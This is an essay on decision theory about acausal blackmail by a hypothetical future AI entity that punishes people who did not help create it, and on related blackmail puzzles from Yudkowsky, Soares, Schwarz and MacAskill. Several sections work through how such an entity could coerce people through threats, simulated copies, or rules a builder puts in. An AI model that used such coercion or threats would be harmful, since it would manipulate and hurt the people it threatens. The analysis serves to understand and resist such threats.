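The target could still learn something if her reasoning showed that all minds of a certain kind are updateless and that updateless minds do not bluff. But the claim that updateless minds do not bluff is false as stated, because bluffing is the best policy if people cannot distinguish punishers from bluffers. So the questioner's reply shows that a rough prediction could be good enough in principle, but the participant's argument still gives a strong reason to think that the target's prediction is not, because it depends on the entity's motives and not on its final decision.

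Ordinary threateners deal with this problem by giving evidence. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes threats workable, describes the trick of carrying out part of the threat. Someone who could destroy $10,000 of another person's money might begin by destroying $100. Such tricks do not work, according to the essay, for a threat that somebody can carry out only in the distant future, when the conflict is long over. The target here has received no signal at all, and the essay adds that a rational person should be moved only by strong signals, because threateners have an interest in looking committed whatever they intend.

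If the entity can predict the target well but is opaque to her, the imbalance may even favour her. The essay reports an argument that the worse predictor gains, because only she can make commitments that the other side can check. It treats the matter as unsettled, since even if two agents could read each other's programs perfectly, the threatener might back off on seeing that the other would refuse, or the other might give in on seeing that the threatener would follow through. The second outcome requires the target to see the threatener's commitment, which she cannot do when the entity is opaque to her.

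### Threats that a builder puts in

These obstacles need not stop a human who wants to build an entity that punishes. He is alive at the same time as the people he wants to influence, so he can announce his plan, show them the design, collect their help, and then build the entity to do what he said. His influence on them is causal, so a builder who follows CDT could find the plan worthwhile. Kavka describes the same move in deterrence, where a defender whose threats are not believable can hand control of the punishment to someone who badly wants to inflict it, or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically.

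Such a threat is an ordinary causal one, which the builder makes and the entity carries out. The builder might bluff by announcing the punishment and then leaving it out of the design, but he would find this harder than the entity would. A large project has many members who could reveal the bluff, which makes it more like Kavka's nation than like a mind nobody has met. If he could not keep a bluff secret, he would have to build the punishment in.

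The builder would also have to make the entity's disposition to punish last. If he gives the entity some other main goal and adds a rule that it must punish people who refused, each punishment sets back that goal, so an entity able to rewrite itself would have a reason to delete the rule. If he instead makes punishing refusers one of its goals, deleting that goal would lead to fewer punishments, which would be a loss by its current values. Soares and Fallenstein make a related point about decision theories, that an intelligent agent will improve its means of hitting its target but will not by default replace the target. A builder who made the entity fully updateless could likewise expect it to stay that way, though it would then punish only if a policy of punishing served its goals.

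The target's inability to affect whether the entity is created protects her less here. A builder who wanted only practical help would gain nothing by threatening someone who couldn't give any, but he might find it simpler to have the entity punish everyone who didn't help than to have it work out what each person could have done. A committed entity built to follow that rule would punish her too. Complying would protect her causally, because the rule exempts people who comply.

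Another participant in the 2026 discussion could not see why anybody would build such an entity, and the questioner did not expect people to do it deliberately either. One possible motive is to frighten people into helping, but this is risky for the builder, who would be creating something powerful that wants to punish people and trusting himself to have written its rule correctly. It also requires publicity, because a secret design frightens nobody. Someone who has heard of no such project therefore has some evidence that no builder is trying to coerce her in this way. This is not evidence against a builder who wants people punished for its own sake, since he has no need to warn them.

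## Influence through copies and people who reason alike

So far the target has decided alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent who accepts acausal influence counts her copy's move along with her own. The same reasoning could weaken the protection that powerlessness gives a person against the entity. Many other people may be reasoning about the threat just as she does. If her choice matches theirs, so that they all comply or all refuse, together they may be able to do what none of them could do alone.

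The claim that she cannot affect the entity's creation can therefore mean either that her own act doesn't cause any change in the chance of creation, or that the chance stays the same whatever she and everyone whose choices are correlated with hers decide. The first is enough to make *d* zero for a follower of CDT, but a follower of EDT or FDT needs the second.

### A thousand small contributions

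Suppose that 1,000 people could each raise the chance of creation by 0.00001, and that their contributions add up, so the chance rises by 0.01 if they all comply. Under CDT, each person counts only her own 0.00001, because her choice doesn't affect what the other 999 do. If she is sure that the others will decide as she does, and she treats their choices as her own, she counts the full 0.01.

Few groups are so uniform, but even a weak correlation can make a large difference. Suppose each of the others is 10 percentage points more likely to comply if she complies than if she refuses. About 100 more of them can then be expected to comply if she does, so *d* is about 0.001, a hundred times what she could do alone.

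An EDT agent may include people whose choices merely correlate with hers, while an FDT agent includes only those who share her reasoning. Nobody has said precisely how similar two people's reasoning must be. Her conclusion about acausal threats doesn't affect the many people who would work on such a project without ever thinking about those threats.

The target's choice goes with the choices of people in her own position, because her reasoning starts from the premise that she has no power over the entity's creation. A builder who reasons exactly as she does but could speed the project up can't use that premise, so the two can reach different decisions, just as two working calculators show different numbers for different sums. An FDT agent can decide to refuse when she is powerless without deciding what a builder should do. The people in the target's position are individually as weak as she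 is, so they matter only if there are enough of them.

### The entity's calculation for a group

An entity that threatened one person with an influence of 0.01 gained 1.6 in the earlier example. It is tempting to conclude that it would gain as much by threatening 1,000 people who have that influence between them. But the earlier figure included the cost of punishing only one person. With *V* = 1,000, *k* = 1, *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.2 and *q*₀ = 0 as before, the gain from threatening one member of the group is

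*G* = 0.2 × 0.00001 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.002 − 0.4 = −0.398.

Threatening all 1,000 multiplies both terms by 1,000. The entity gains 2 from the extra chance of creation and loses an expected 400 from punishing, for a net loss of 398.

The correlation between the 1,000 people's decisions hardly affects this result. If they decide independently, about 200 comply. If they all decide alike, there is a one-in-five chance that everyone complies, and otherwise nobody does. The average number of compliers is 200 either way, so the average benefit is the same. The only difference is that when people decide independently, the compliers make the entity slightly more likely to exist and have to punish those who don't comply, which raises the expected loss from 400 to about 401.6.

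A member of the group who follows FDT can therefore say that a good deal depends on her decision, but she can't infer from this that the entity has more reason to threaten her. An entity that valued existing more than 200,000 times as much as not having to carry out a punishment would gain by threatening all 1,000 members, but it would also gain by threatening any one of them alone.

Two further assumptions could make the threat worthwhile at the original values. One is that a single punishment influences many people. Suppose that the entity would punish only a few refusers, chosen by lot, and that a fifth of the group would still comply. The benefit is still 2, and each planned punishment reduces this by 0.5 on average because the entity has an even chance of existing. The entity would gain 0.5 by planning to punish three people and would break even at four. But each refuser would run a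 risk of less than 1 in 200, which would probably influence her less than certain punishment. If compliance fell in proportion to the risk, the entity would lose by making the threat.

The other assumption is that creation needs a minimum number of helpers. Suppose the entity is certain to exist if at least 150 of the 1,000 people help, and cannot exist otherwise. Nobody helps without a threat, but about 200 people help under one, and if they decide independently, the number almost never falls below 150. The entity gains 1,000 by existing and loses 800 by punishing the refusers, for a net gain of 200. Yet any one person's help would be decisive only about six times in a million. A follower of CDT in this group would be right to think she has almost no influence over whether the entity exists, but the entity would still have a reason to threaten the group.

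The entity would do better still if it could exempt her, because threatening her adds about 0.001 to its expected benefit and 0.8 to its expected loss. But everyone else in the group could expect an exemption on the same grounds, and if they all did, nobody would help.

But this entity's existence depends entirely on the group. If it had had an even chance of existing without their help, reaching the minimum would have been worth only 500 to it, and the threat would have left it 300 worse off. If the entity will exist whatever all 1,000 people do, they cannot help create it, and a minimum number of helpers makes no difference.

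### Acts that are signs of a good outcome

How easily a threat could influence people through such reasoning depends partly on whether they treat their own choices as evidence about things they can't cause. Quattrone and Tversky tested whether people do this in two experiments in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984).

In the first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes the cover story. After the first trial, the experimenters said that exercise changes people's tolerance of cold in a way that reveals an inborn heart condition, which shortens life. They told some students that a bad heart would increase tolerance and the others that it would reduce it. The students then spent a minute on an exercise bicycle and put their arms back in the water.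 Most of them shifted in the direction they had been told was a good sign. The average time in the water rose by about 12 seconds among students told that greater tolerance was the good sign, and fell by about 8 seconds among those told that lower tolerance was.

In the second experiment, 315 undergraduates answered a questionnaire about an imaginary election. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of anonymous student notes, the students were asked to imagine supporting one of two parties. Each party had 4 million supporters, and another 4 million voters were independents. Some students read that the two parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win. One vote has the same causal effect in both cases,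 but only in the second could a student take her own decision to vote as a sign that her party would win. More of the students who read the second account said they would vote. Quattrone and Tversky called this way of thinking the "voter's illusion".

The cold-water experiment is the more persuasive of the two, because the students had to bear real discomfort or cut the trial short. People who say they would vote in an imaginary election may still stay at home in a real one, according to the notes.

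Later experiments have looked for similar behaviour in other tasks rather than repeating either procedure. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec asked people to assess their own performance in a competitive categorisation task. The assessments could not improve the performance, but people repeatedly deceived themselves when making them, and the size of the financial incentive affected the amount of self-deception. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) reports four experiments using a dot-tracking task. They tested whether this kind of self-deception needs a situation vague enough for a person to treat something she did on purpose as something she merely observed.

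That condition makes sense, because a student who knew she was keeping her arm in the water to get a good result would also know that the result was weak evidence about her heart. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec quote the philosopher Alfred Mele, who suggests that the wish for a healthy heart led the students both to try to shift their tolerance and to believe that they were not trying. They reply that something in the student must then register both her natural tolerance and the tolerance she is faking. They propose instead that one part of the mind chooses the act and another draws conclusions from it. On their model, a person adds the pleasure of the good news to the ordinary advantages and disadvantages of the act.

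All these experiments test how people reason and leave open whether they reason well. In the cold-water test, a student's heart contains no model of her reasoning, so the case resembles the smoking lesion puzzle, and followers of both CDT and FDT would call the shift a mistake. They might disagree about the voters. If other supporters are weighing the same considerations, a follower of FDT might say that their turnout does depend on a voter's decision. The voter would be wrong to think that her vote causes theirs, but calling her belief an "illusion" assumes that no other kind of dependence matters.

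An entity estimating *q* needs to know how people behave, and the experiments suggest that a sign can affect what people do even if they would reject the reasoning once they noticed it. But an experimenter had just told the students what each result would mean, whereas the target has to work out both the threat and the correlation for herself.

### A copy that the entity runs

Once the entity exists, it might be able to simulate the target, creating a copy that matches her more closely than any like-minded stranger. It could place the copy in what seems to be her original situation and let it choose. The original chose before the entity existed, and the copy chooses afterwards. But if both apply the same reasoning to the same information, they reach the same decision, and a follower of FDT would regard herself as deciding for both.

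The simulation could also frighten someone who rejects acausal influence. If she can't tell whether she is the original or the copy, she has to consider that the entity may control everything around her. It could then use ordinary causal means to punish her for refusing.

A forum post, *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, argues that merely thinking about the threat is evidence of being a copy. It compares two hypotheses. On the first, the world is as it appears, and perhaps one person in 10,000 ever thinks about the threat. On the second, the universe is full of simulated people who are thinking about it. If someone regards herself as a random pick from all observers, her chance of thinking about the threat is 1 in 10,000 on the first hypothesis and nearly 1 on the second. Finding that she is thinking about it therefore multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 10,000, which would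 raise them from one in a billion to about one in 100,000.

The post's writer saw two weaknesses in this. The same argument favours any hypothesis on which most observers share her thoughts, and may lead to the conclusion that hers is the only mind. It also depends on a disputed way of counting observers. On a rival view, each hypothesis contains exactly one observer who is her, so her thoughts don't favour either. Even if the multiplication is right, it starts from the probability that an entity exists and has chosen to fill the universe with these particular simulations, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

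For the copy's decision to match the original's, the entity would also have to know how the original reasoned, what she knew and believed when she chose, and what her surroundings looked like to her. One participant in the 2026 discussion doubted that enough of anyone's brain state would survive. After allowing for several other unlikely steps, this participant estimated that a person's response could change her chance of punishment by about one in 10 billion. The questioner thought the change was more than one in 1,000, and replied that the copy would only need to be good enough not to know that it was a simulation.

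The reply doesn't distinguish between using the copy to frighten the original and using it to learn about her decision. A rough copy might be unable to tell that it was a simulation, so the original might fear being one herself. But the copy's decision would be poor evidence of hers. If the entity had so little information that the copy matched her only half the time, it could learn as much by tossing a coin.

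The entity also could not tell the copy what it wanted, because the original received no message. A copy that received one would be in a different situation and would have evidence that it was a copy. The original and the copy would both have to infer the demand from general reasoning, but a different simulator with the opposite demand could leave them with exactly the same evidence.

Even a perfect copy gives the target no additional power over the entity's creation, because the copy acts inside a simulation that the entity started after coming into existence. The prospect of copies might make the original more willing to comply, which raises *q*. If *d* is zero, the entity gains nothing from this and uses resources on every copy it runs. If *d* is above zero, running copies might be worthwhile as part of a policy, but bluffing would again take fewer resources.

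The post also suggests that an entity might punish people because it suspects that it is a simulation and that whoever is running it would punish it for not punishing others. The target's inability to affect whether the entity is created would not protect her then, because the entity would be trying to save itself. But the simulator above it would also need a motive, as would each simulator above that, up to one that was not afraid of anybody. The entity also has no evidence that a simulator would want it to punish people rather than leave them alone.

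### The same correlation for refusing and complying

Correlated choices may reassure someone who worries about the threat. One person's refusal seems too small to discourage an entity, but it looks more substantial if 999 others refuse when she does. If all 1,000 would always refuse, the entity would lose 500 on average from a policy of punishing them and gain nothing.

But the correlation also applies to compliance. If all 1,000 would always comply with the threat, the entity would have nobody to punish, and the extra 0.01 in its chance of creation would be worth 10 to it. If the target counts the other 999 when she considers what refusing would achieve, she must also count them when she considers what complying would achieve. Once she relies on the group, she has to show that the whole group's influence on creation, not just her own, is zero or at least too small to make the punishments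 worthwhile for the entity. Otherwise the entity may again have an incentive to threaten her.

One participant in the 2026 discussion reasoned the same way, asking whether the questioner had thought about the threat deeply enough to help the entity target other people. The answer might be evidence of whether other people had done the same to the questioner. Anyone who treats her own restraint as evidence that others have held back must also treat a lapse as evidence that they have not.

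This symmetry doesn't depend on the example. Suppose each of the others complies 25% of the time if she complies and 15% of the time if she refuses. They then refuse 75% of the time if she complies and 85% of the time if she refuses. The difference is 10 points for both complying and refusing, so the correlation can't be strong for refusing and weak for complying.

She can avoid the problem if she doesn't rely on the group. Suppose the entity predicts her individually and uses that prediction to decide whether to threaten her. Her refusal can then influence its policy towards her even if nobody else reasons as she does, and only her own influence on its creation counts. If she has none, her compliance does nothing to help bring it about.

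Where she does rely on the group, a modest correlation may not change what the entity does. At the values used here, the entity would lose about 370 by threatening the group if a quarter of its members complied, and about 420 if 15% did. If the entity valued existing at a million times the cost of a punishment, it would gain in both cases. Her decision would affect the entity's policy only if the correlation were strong enough to move the group's compliance rate across the threat's break-even point, which is about 98% at the original values.

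## Refusing blackmail once the threat is in place

A readiness to refuse can protect someone from a threat only if the threatener foresees it and cares about it. It is hard to tell whether the entity would, because nobody has met it or knows how it would predict anyone. Ordinary blackmail is easier to analyse, since the threatener clearly exists and the victim receives his demand. People dispute whether the victim should refuse even after the demand has come, when paying looks like the smaller loss.

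### A virus that only a payment can stop

Soares and Fallenstein call their main example counterfactual blackmail. As in evidential blackmail, an honest researcher has the program of an artificial agent that trades on the stock market, and can predict it perfectly. This time he has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. After he releases it, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million in that time. He dislikes risk, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. If he releases it, he sends the agent proof along with his demand.

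When the proof arrives, an agent that follows CDT can't undo the release, so it pays $100 million rather than lose $150 million. An agent that follows EDT also pays, because it already knows that the virus is out. The researcher released the virus because he foresaw this. If the agent had been certain to refuse, he would not have released it, and the agent would have lost nothing.

The example avoids a problem the entity would face with failed threats. The researcher never has to decide whether to punish a refusal, because the virus does its damage automatically. He makes his only decision while he still expects to profit.

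As in Newcomb's problem, CDT itself recommends becoming an agent that refuses, as long as the change happens before the researcher acquires the program. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should choose among policies, and even a version of CDT that chose this way would refuse here.

### A prediction made from the original program

In retro blackmail, the researcher gets a copy of the agent's original program. The agent then has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to use the virus, and his prediction allows for this. The agent would do best to rewrite itself to refuse, because the researcher could work out from the original program that it would do so, and would leave it alone.

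An agent that started with CDT does not take this chance because, as with Monday's predictor, it treats the researcher's forecast as independent of what it does now. If the researcher will forecast a refusal, he won't release the virus, and the change is unnecessary. If he will forecast payment, he will release the virus, and the change will make the agent lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of the second forecast would pay $49 million to stop somebody from installing the change. The researcher can follow this reasoning too, so he forecasts payment and releases the virus.

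An agent that chooses among policies still faces this problem if it counts only the effects of its policy. It must also recognise, as an agent that follows FDT does, that the researcher's forecast and its own decision come from the same reasoning. An FDT agent concludes that if it decides to make itself refuse, the program the researcher is studying will decide the same.

### With the letter in hand

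Yudkowsky and Soares present a similar case, mechanical blackmail, to show what FDT recommends once the threat has arrived. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has now received the blackmail letter.

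Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $1,000. A follower of FDT reasons that if her decision procedure led her to refuse, the blackmailer would have foreseen it and never started the program. She therefore compares losing $1,000 with receiving no letter, and refuses.

Once the letter has arrived, it sounds absurd to refuse on the grounds that refusing prevents the letter from being sent. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that followers of CDT also imagine something impossible, a perfect predictor who foresaw payment but was refused. That is fair, but it means a perfect predictor is a poor test of the two theories, because an agent who refuses never receives the letter. The dispute matters in practice only if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes.

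### How reliable the blackmailer has to be

Suppose the researcher with the virus predicts correctly with probability *a*, whichever policy the agent has. If its policy is to pay, it receives the threat with probability *a* and loses 100*a* on average, in millions of dollars. If its policy is to refuse, it receives the threat only when he makes a mistake, and loses 150(1 − *a*). Refusing is better when

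150(1 − *a*) < 100*a*,

which means when *a* is above 0.6. If he is right 90% of the time, an agent that pays loses $90 million on average and one that refuses loses $15 million. If he is only guessing, the losses are $50 million and $75 million, and paying is better.

Some threateners might ignore their predictions. Let *u* be the share of researchers who release the virus whatever they predict, and suppose the rest predict perfectly. An agent that pays always receives the threat and loses 100. An agent that refuses receives it only from the researchers who ignore their predictions, so it loses 150*u* on average. Refusing is better when *u* is below two thirds. If the other researchers are right only 80% of the time, *u* must be below one half for refusing to be better.

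All these limits follow from one rule. Let *D* be the demand and *H* the harm from refusing it. Refusing is the better policy when

(chance of a threat if she would refuse) ÷ (chance of a threat if she would pay) < *D*/*H*.

For the virus, *D*/*H* is two thirds, so a policy of refusing has to reduce the chance of a threat by more than a third. The smaller the demand is compared with the harm, the larger this reduction has to be.

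| Demand | Harm | Accuracy above which refusing is better | Share ignoring predictions below which refusing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$100 million** | $150 million | 60% | 67% |
| **$99,000** | $100,000 | 50.3% | 99% |
| **$1,000** | $1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| **$1** | $100,000 | 99.999% | 0.001% |

Yudkowsky and Soares give a calculation of this kind for mechanical blackmail. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents who would refuse, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average, while paying loses $1,000. A follower of FDT therefore refuses, even when she holds the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%, which is just above the break-even point of 0.1%.

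So a follower of FDT does sometimes give in, but she decides using the probabilities as they stood before the threat arrived. An agent that refuses and still receives a threat can infer that the threatener either made a mistake or ignored his prediction. Refusal evidently could not have deterred this threat, but that is no reason to pay, because an agent that paid on those grounds would have had a policy of paying all along, and accurate predictors would have foreseen it.

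### Threats that do not respond to refusal

If a threatener would act the same way whatever the agent's policy, refusing prevents nothing. The ratio in the rule is then 1, and refusing is better only if meeting the demand would be worse than suffering the harm, in which case anyone would refuse.

Soares makes the same point about Newcomb's problem in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He imagines a being called Omicron who puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another, and lets the agent take either or both. An agent that follows FDT takes both, because Omicron did not base the contents on any prediction. Taking only one box makes sense only if the predictor's act is at least slightly sensitive to the agent's choice. With the usual prizes, the predictor has to be right just more than 50.05% of the time, because the million is so much larger than the $1,000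 the agent gives up.

A researcher who releases the virus without consulting any prediction is like Omicron. An agent should pay if it knows that it is dealing with such a researcher and that nobody else's behaviour depends on how it responds, and both CDT and FDT recommend this.

The decision is harder if other threateners are watching. Soares gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. An agent that follows FDT would normally defect, since the rock can't respond. But suppose one opponent in ten is a rock, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with both them and a rock. The agent should then cooperate with rocks too.

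Blackmail can have the same structure. Suppose a tenth of researchers ignore predictions. If the agent can recognise them, it can pay them and refuse everyone else, which loses $10 million on average, compared with $15 million for refusing everyone. But if the other researchers can convincingly pretend to ignore predictions, an agent that makes this exception will end up paying them too. Its average loss then rises to $100 million, so it would do better to refuse everyone.

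A threatener might therefore try to gain an advantage by deliberately ignoring predictions, but the payoffs limit how far this strategy can spread. A researcher who releases the virus on everyone gains $100 million from each agent that pays and loses $150 million on each that refuses, so he breaks even only if 60% pay. The mechanical blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so she would need more than 99.9% of her victims to pay. Where many people refuse, anyone who cares about these losses does worse by making indiscriminate threats than by making none.

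Retaliation makes threats even less profitable. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can destroy his $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself. If she threatened many people like Bob indiscriminately, she would break even when a third of them paid. If they were all certain to retaliate against an attack by destroying $2,000 of her money, she would need five in seven to pay.

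There is also a purely causal reason to refuse, which is that paying one blackmailer can encourage others. The essay mentions the United States' public policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands. Even a follower of CDT would refuse to pay for the virus if paying would lead to more than half of another $100 million demand on average. To test whether refusal makes sense without such effects, we have to suppose that nobody will ever threaten the agent again.

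### Whether refusing is "insane"

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, imagines a man who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public. He can keep it secret by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer, who is extremely reliable but not infallible. The man is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again. FDT tells him not to pay, on the grounds that blackmailers usually don't target people who won't pay. Schwarz calls this recommendation "insane". The man is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer avoid it.

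In 2022 a commenter objected that FDT would recommend paying if the blackmailer was fallible and the demand was small enough. Schwarz answered that some possible blackmailer would still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. Both are right. If being ruined is equivalent to losing $100,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in 100,000 cases. Real blackmailers are far less reliable than that, so a follower of FDT would nearly always pay the dollar. But Schwarz is objecting to the principle, so he needs only one possible case.

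The LessWrong user dxu replied that the man can't assume he is real, because he might be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning, and whether he is depends on whether he pays. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. Schwarz's answer is stronger if the blackmailer only reasons about her victims, since a person who exists only as an assumption in someone's argument can't wonder what to do.

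The reply is stronger if the blackmailer runs conscious simulations, but then, as in the Prometheus problem, followers of CDT have the same reason to refuse. Suppose an agent facing the virus thinks they are equally likely to be real or the researcher's simulation, and cares about the real agent's money. If they are the simulation, refusing prevents the release and saves the real agent at least $100 million. If they are real, refusing costs an extra $50 million, so refusing is better on average.

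Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the argument that agents who refuse end up better off, but whether they do depends on which agents one compares. Suppose the researcher who is right 90% of the time meets 1,000 agents who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse. He threatens 900 of the first group and 100 of the second. Counting the agents he doesn't threaten, those who would pay lose an average of $90 million and those who would refuse lose an average of $15 million. Among the agents he threatens, those who pay lose $100 million each and those who refuse lose $150 million. Schwarz thinks it is more appropriate to compare agents who face the same choice, however they came to face it. He admits that he can't prove this, and that neither side can establish its verdict from neutral premises.

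Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the problem itself. A recent blog essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, so that believing in it makes no one better off. This example is not fair, because the government punishes a belief. The blackmailer, like Newcomb's predictor, responds only to what she expects people to do. Schwarz raises a more serious objection to the idea of fairness. A follower of CDT can call blackmail unfair too, because the outcome depends partly on a forecast that is already beyond the agent's control.

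Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that, since even CDT recommends precommitting to refuse before the prediction is made, it should be rational to act as though one had done so. The idea of cooperating with one's past self makes such a refusal easier to understand, but it gives someone who first thinks about blackmail when she opens the letter no reason to refuse.

Schwarz suggests that an agent could also deter blackmailers by having different desires. A man with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay, so he would refuse even if he followed CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. This probably describes how people resist blackmail better than FDT does. But for pride to make an agent refuse to pay in the virus case, it would have to matter more to the agent than $50 million, and the agent would then refuse even if every researcher ignored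 predictions. A follower of FDT would pay in that case and save the $50 million.

### MacAskill's bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) generalizes Schwarz's complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Under his principle of "Guaranteed Payoffs", someone who is certain what state the world is in and what each of her acts would lead to should choose the act with the best outcome. Someone who refuses to pay while holding the letter violates this principle if she is certain the blackmailer's program will run.

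In MacAskill's main example, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in the left-hand box if she foresaw that the person would take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The person can see the bomb, and the predictor left a note explaining that she expected the person to take the right-hand box. According to MacAskill, FDT implies that the person should take the left-hand box and burn to death.

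FDT gives this answer because taking the left-hand box is an excellent policy when judged before the prediction. It saves $100 almost every time and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of causing death. Someone would have to value her life at more than $10²⁶ to think that risk too high. But the person in the example is looking at the bomb, and it is very hard to believe that she should die because her policy would have saved her $100 in other circumstances.

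One reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs leads to bad results elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds someone dying in the desert. The driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, and can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Once she is in the city, she is certain that paying would only lose her money, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep it. But the driver can usually tell that she won't pay, and leaves her behind. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, someone who would keep the money loses $990,000 on average, and someone who would pay loses $10,990.

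Many people think that she should pay, but their reason might be gratitude or her agreement to pay, and neither would apply to blackmail. Schwarz restates a case, devised by a commenter on his post, that avoids these complications. Alice owes Fred $20 for walking her dog, and pays him. Later she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she would have paid him only $10 if she had not foreseen, from reading about FDT, that he would return the $9. Under FDT, Fred should give her the money, since he is then left with $11 instead of $10. Few people would feel obliged to do so. The desert case therefore shows that following Guaranteed Payoffs can leave an agent worse off, but does not show that the principle is false.

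A more practical reply is that anyone who really saw the bomb would have good reason to doubt what she had heard about the predictor. Suppose she values her life at $10 million and had always thought there was a small chance that someone would plant a bomb whatever she was going to do. If that chance was above one in 100,000, even under FDT she should pay the $100, by the same rule that applies to threateners who ignore predictions. This makes FDT's advice much less alarming in practice, but it does not answer MacAskill, who stipulates that the predictor is as reliable as described.

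MacAskill also argues that most ways of predicting people don't involve anything like a model of their reasoning. A predictor might have noticed only that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. FDT would treat this as a correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although much of the motivation for the theory was to justify taking one. He reports Abram Demski's suggestion that FDT's defenders could accept this result. They probably should in the case of blackmail. If a blackmailer threatens all English people because most of them pay, one English person's refusal would not have prevented the threat. The answer is less clear if the blackmailer relies on a person's past conduct, because that conduct may have come from the same reasoning she is using now.

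There are many intermediate cases between a blackmailer who predicts from the agent's nationality and one who has read the agent's program, and somewhere among them FDT has to switch from paying to refusing. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in how the prediction works could make such a difference. But a sudden switch is not a problem in itself, since the advice about the virus also changes abruptly when the researcher's accuracy passes 60%. At that point both policies lose $60 million, so mistaking one side of the threshold for the other costs almost nothing. The same could be true of blackmail if a prediction can depend on someone's reasoning in degrees.

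As with people who reason alike, nobody can yet say precisely how to measure that degree. MacAskill doubts that there is even a fact about whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm, because the answer depends on how one interprets their outputs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. It might be computing different sums, or the same sums in a different notation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020, *Journal of Philosophy*) presents a version of FDT that also relies on this kind of dependence. When a researcher has read an agent's program, his forecast fairly clearly depends on how the agent would decide. When a blackmailer has only a rough impression of her victim, followers of FDT may disagree about whether refusing could have prevented the threat.

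## Whether refusal is sensible for someone who cannot prevent creation

The respondent in the 2026 exchange said that someone who can't affect the entity's creation can't affect its incentives either, but still advised such a person to "remain defiant (to the extent you do have the ability to affect the outcomes)".

The respondent said that refusing helps make blackmail succeed less often, supports coordination among people who refuse, and reduces the entity's effect on the worlds where people refuse. The questioner agreed that refusing was better "all else being equal", but wrote that, faced with the possible punishment, "I might have to give in".

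### What the condition leaves

The words in brackets keep the advice from contradicting what came before it, since a person who affects nothing deters nobody by refusing. With those words, the case for refusing as a deterrent is only as strong as her influence. If the entity wants only to exist and she has no influence on whether it does, that case disappears, but so does the entity's reason to threaten her.

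Refusal may have other effects even if the target cannot prevent the entity's creation. It could discourage an ordinary blackmailer who hears that she doesn't give in to threats, or encourage a friend who is worrying about the same threat. These effects are causal and probably small. Nobody sends an acausal threat or sees her refuse it, so her refusal does little to make blackmail rarer unless she talks about it.

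The respondent's point about worlds is stronger. If the chance of creation is 50%, someone who complies has an even chance of giving up part of her life for an entity that never exists. She can avoid that by refusing, even if she has no influence on the entity.

The questioner was weighing the small benefit everyone gets if blackmail becomes less common against any punishment for refusing, which falls only on the person who refuses. Someone can hope that everybody will refuse and still be afraid to refuse herself, and the respondent's appeal to coordination doesn't address that fear.

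Another participant said that people choose whether acausal blackmail works, since they create the incentive for it by acting on it. The questioner asked whether people always have that choice. The answer matters less than the questioner feared for a target who cannot influence whether the entity is created. An entity that wants only to be created gains nothing from threatening her, even if she knows she would give in.

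### The decision for each kind of entity

The target doesn't know what kind of entity she would face. Let *D* be the cost of complying and *H* the harm of punishment, as in the blackmail cases. Let *r* be the chance that the entity, if it exists, punishes people who refuse, and *s* the chance that it punishes people who comply. She loses *prH* on average if she refuses and *D* + *psH* if she complies, so complying is better when

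*r* − *s* > *D* / (*pH*).

With the invented values *p* = 0.5, *H* = 10,000 and *D* = 10, the right-hand side is 0.002. The table gives her average loss for four kinds of entity.

| Entity, if it exists | Loss if she refuses | Loss if she complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Incentive-driven, wants only to be created, knows she has no influence** | 0 | 10 |
| **Committed to punishing those who refuse** | 5,000 | 10 |
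| **Punishes everyone** | 5,000 | 5,010 |
| **Committed to punishing those who comply** | 0 | 5,010 |

In the first row, refusing costs her nothing, and complying would waste 10. She doesn't need courage or a reputation for firmness to refuse.

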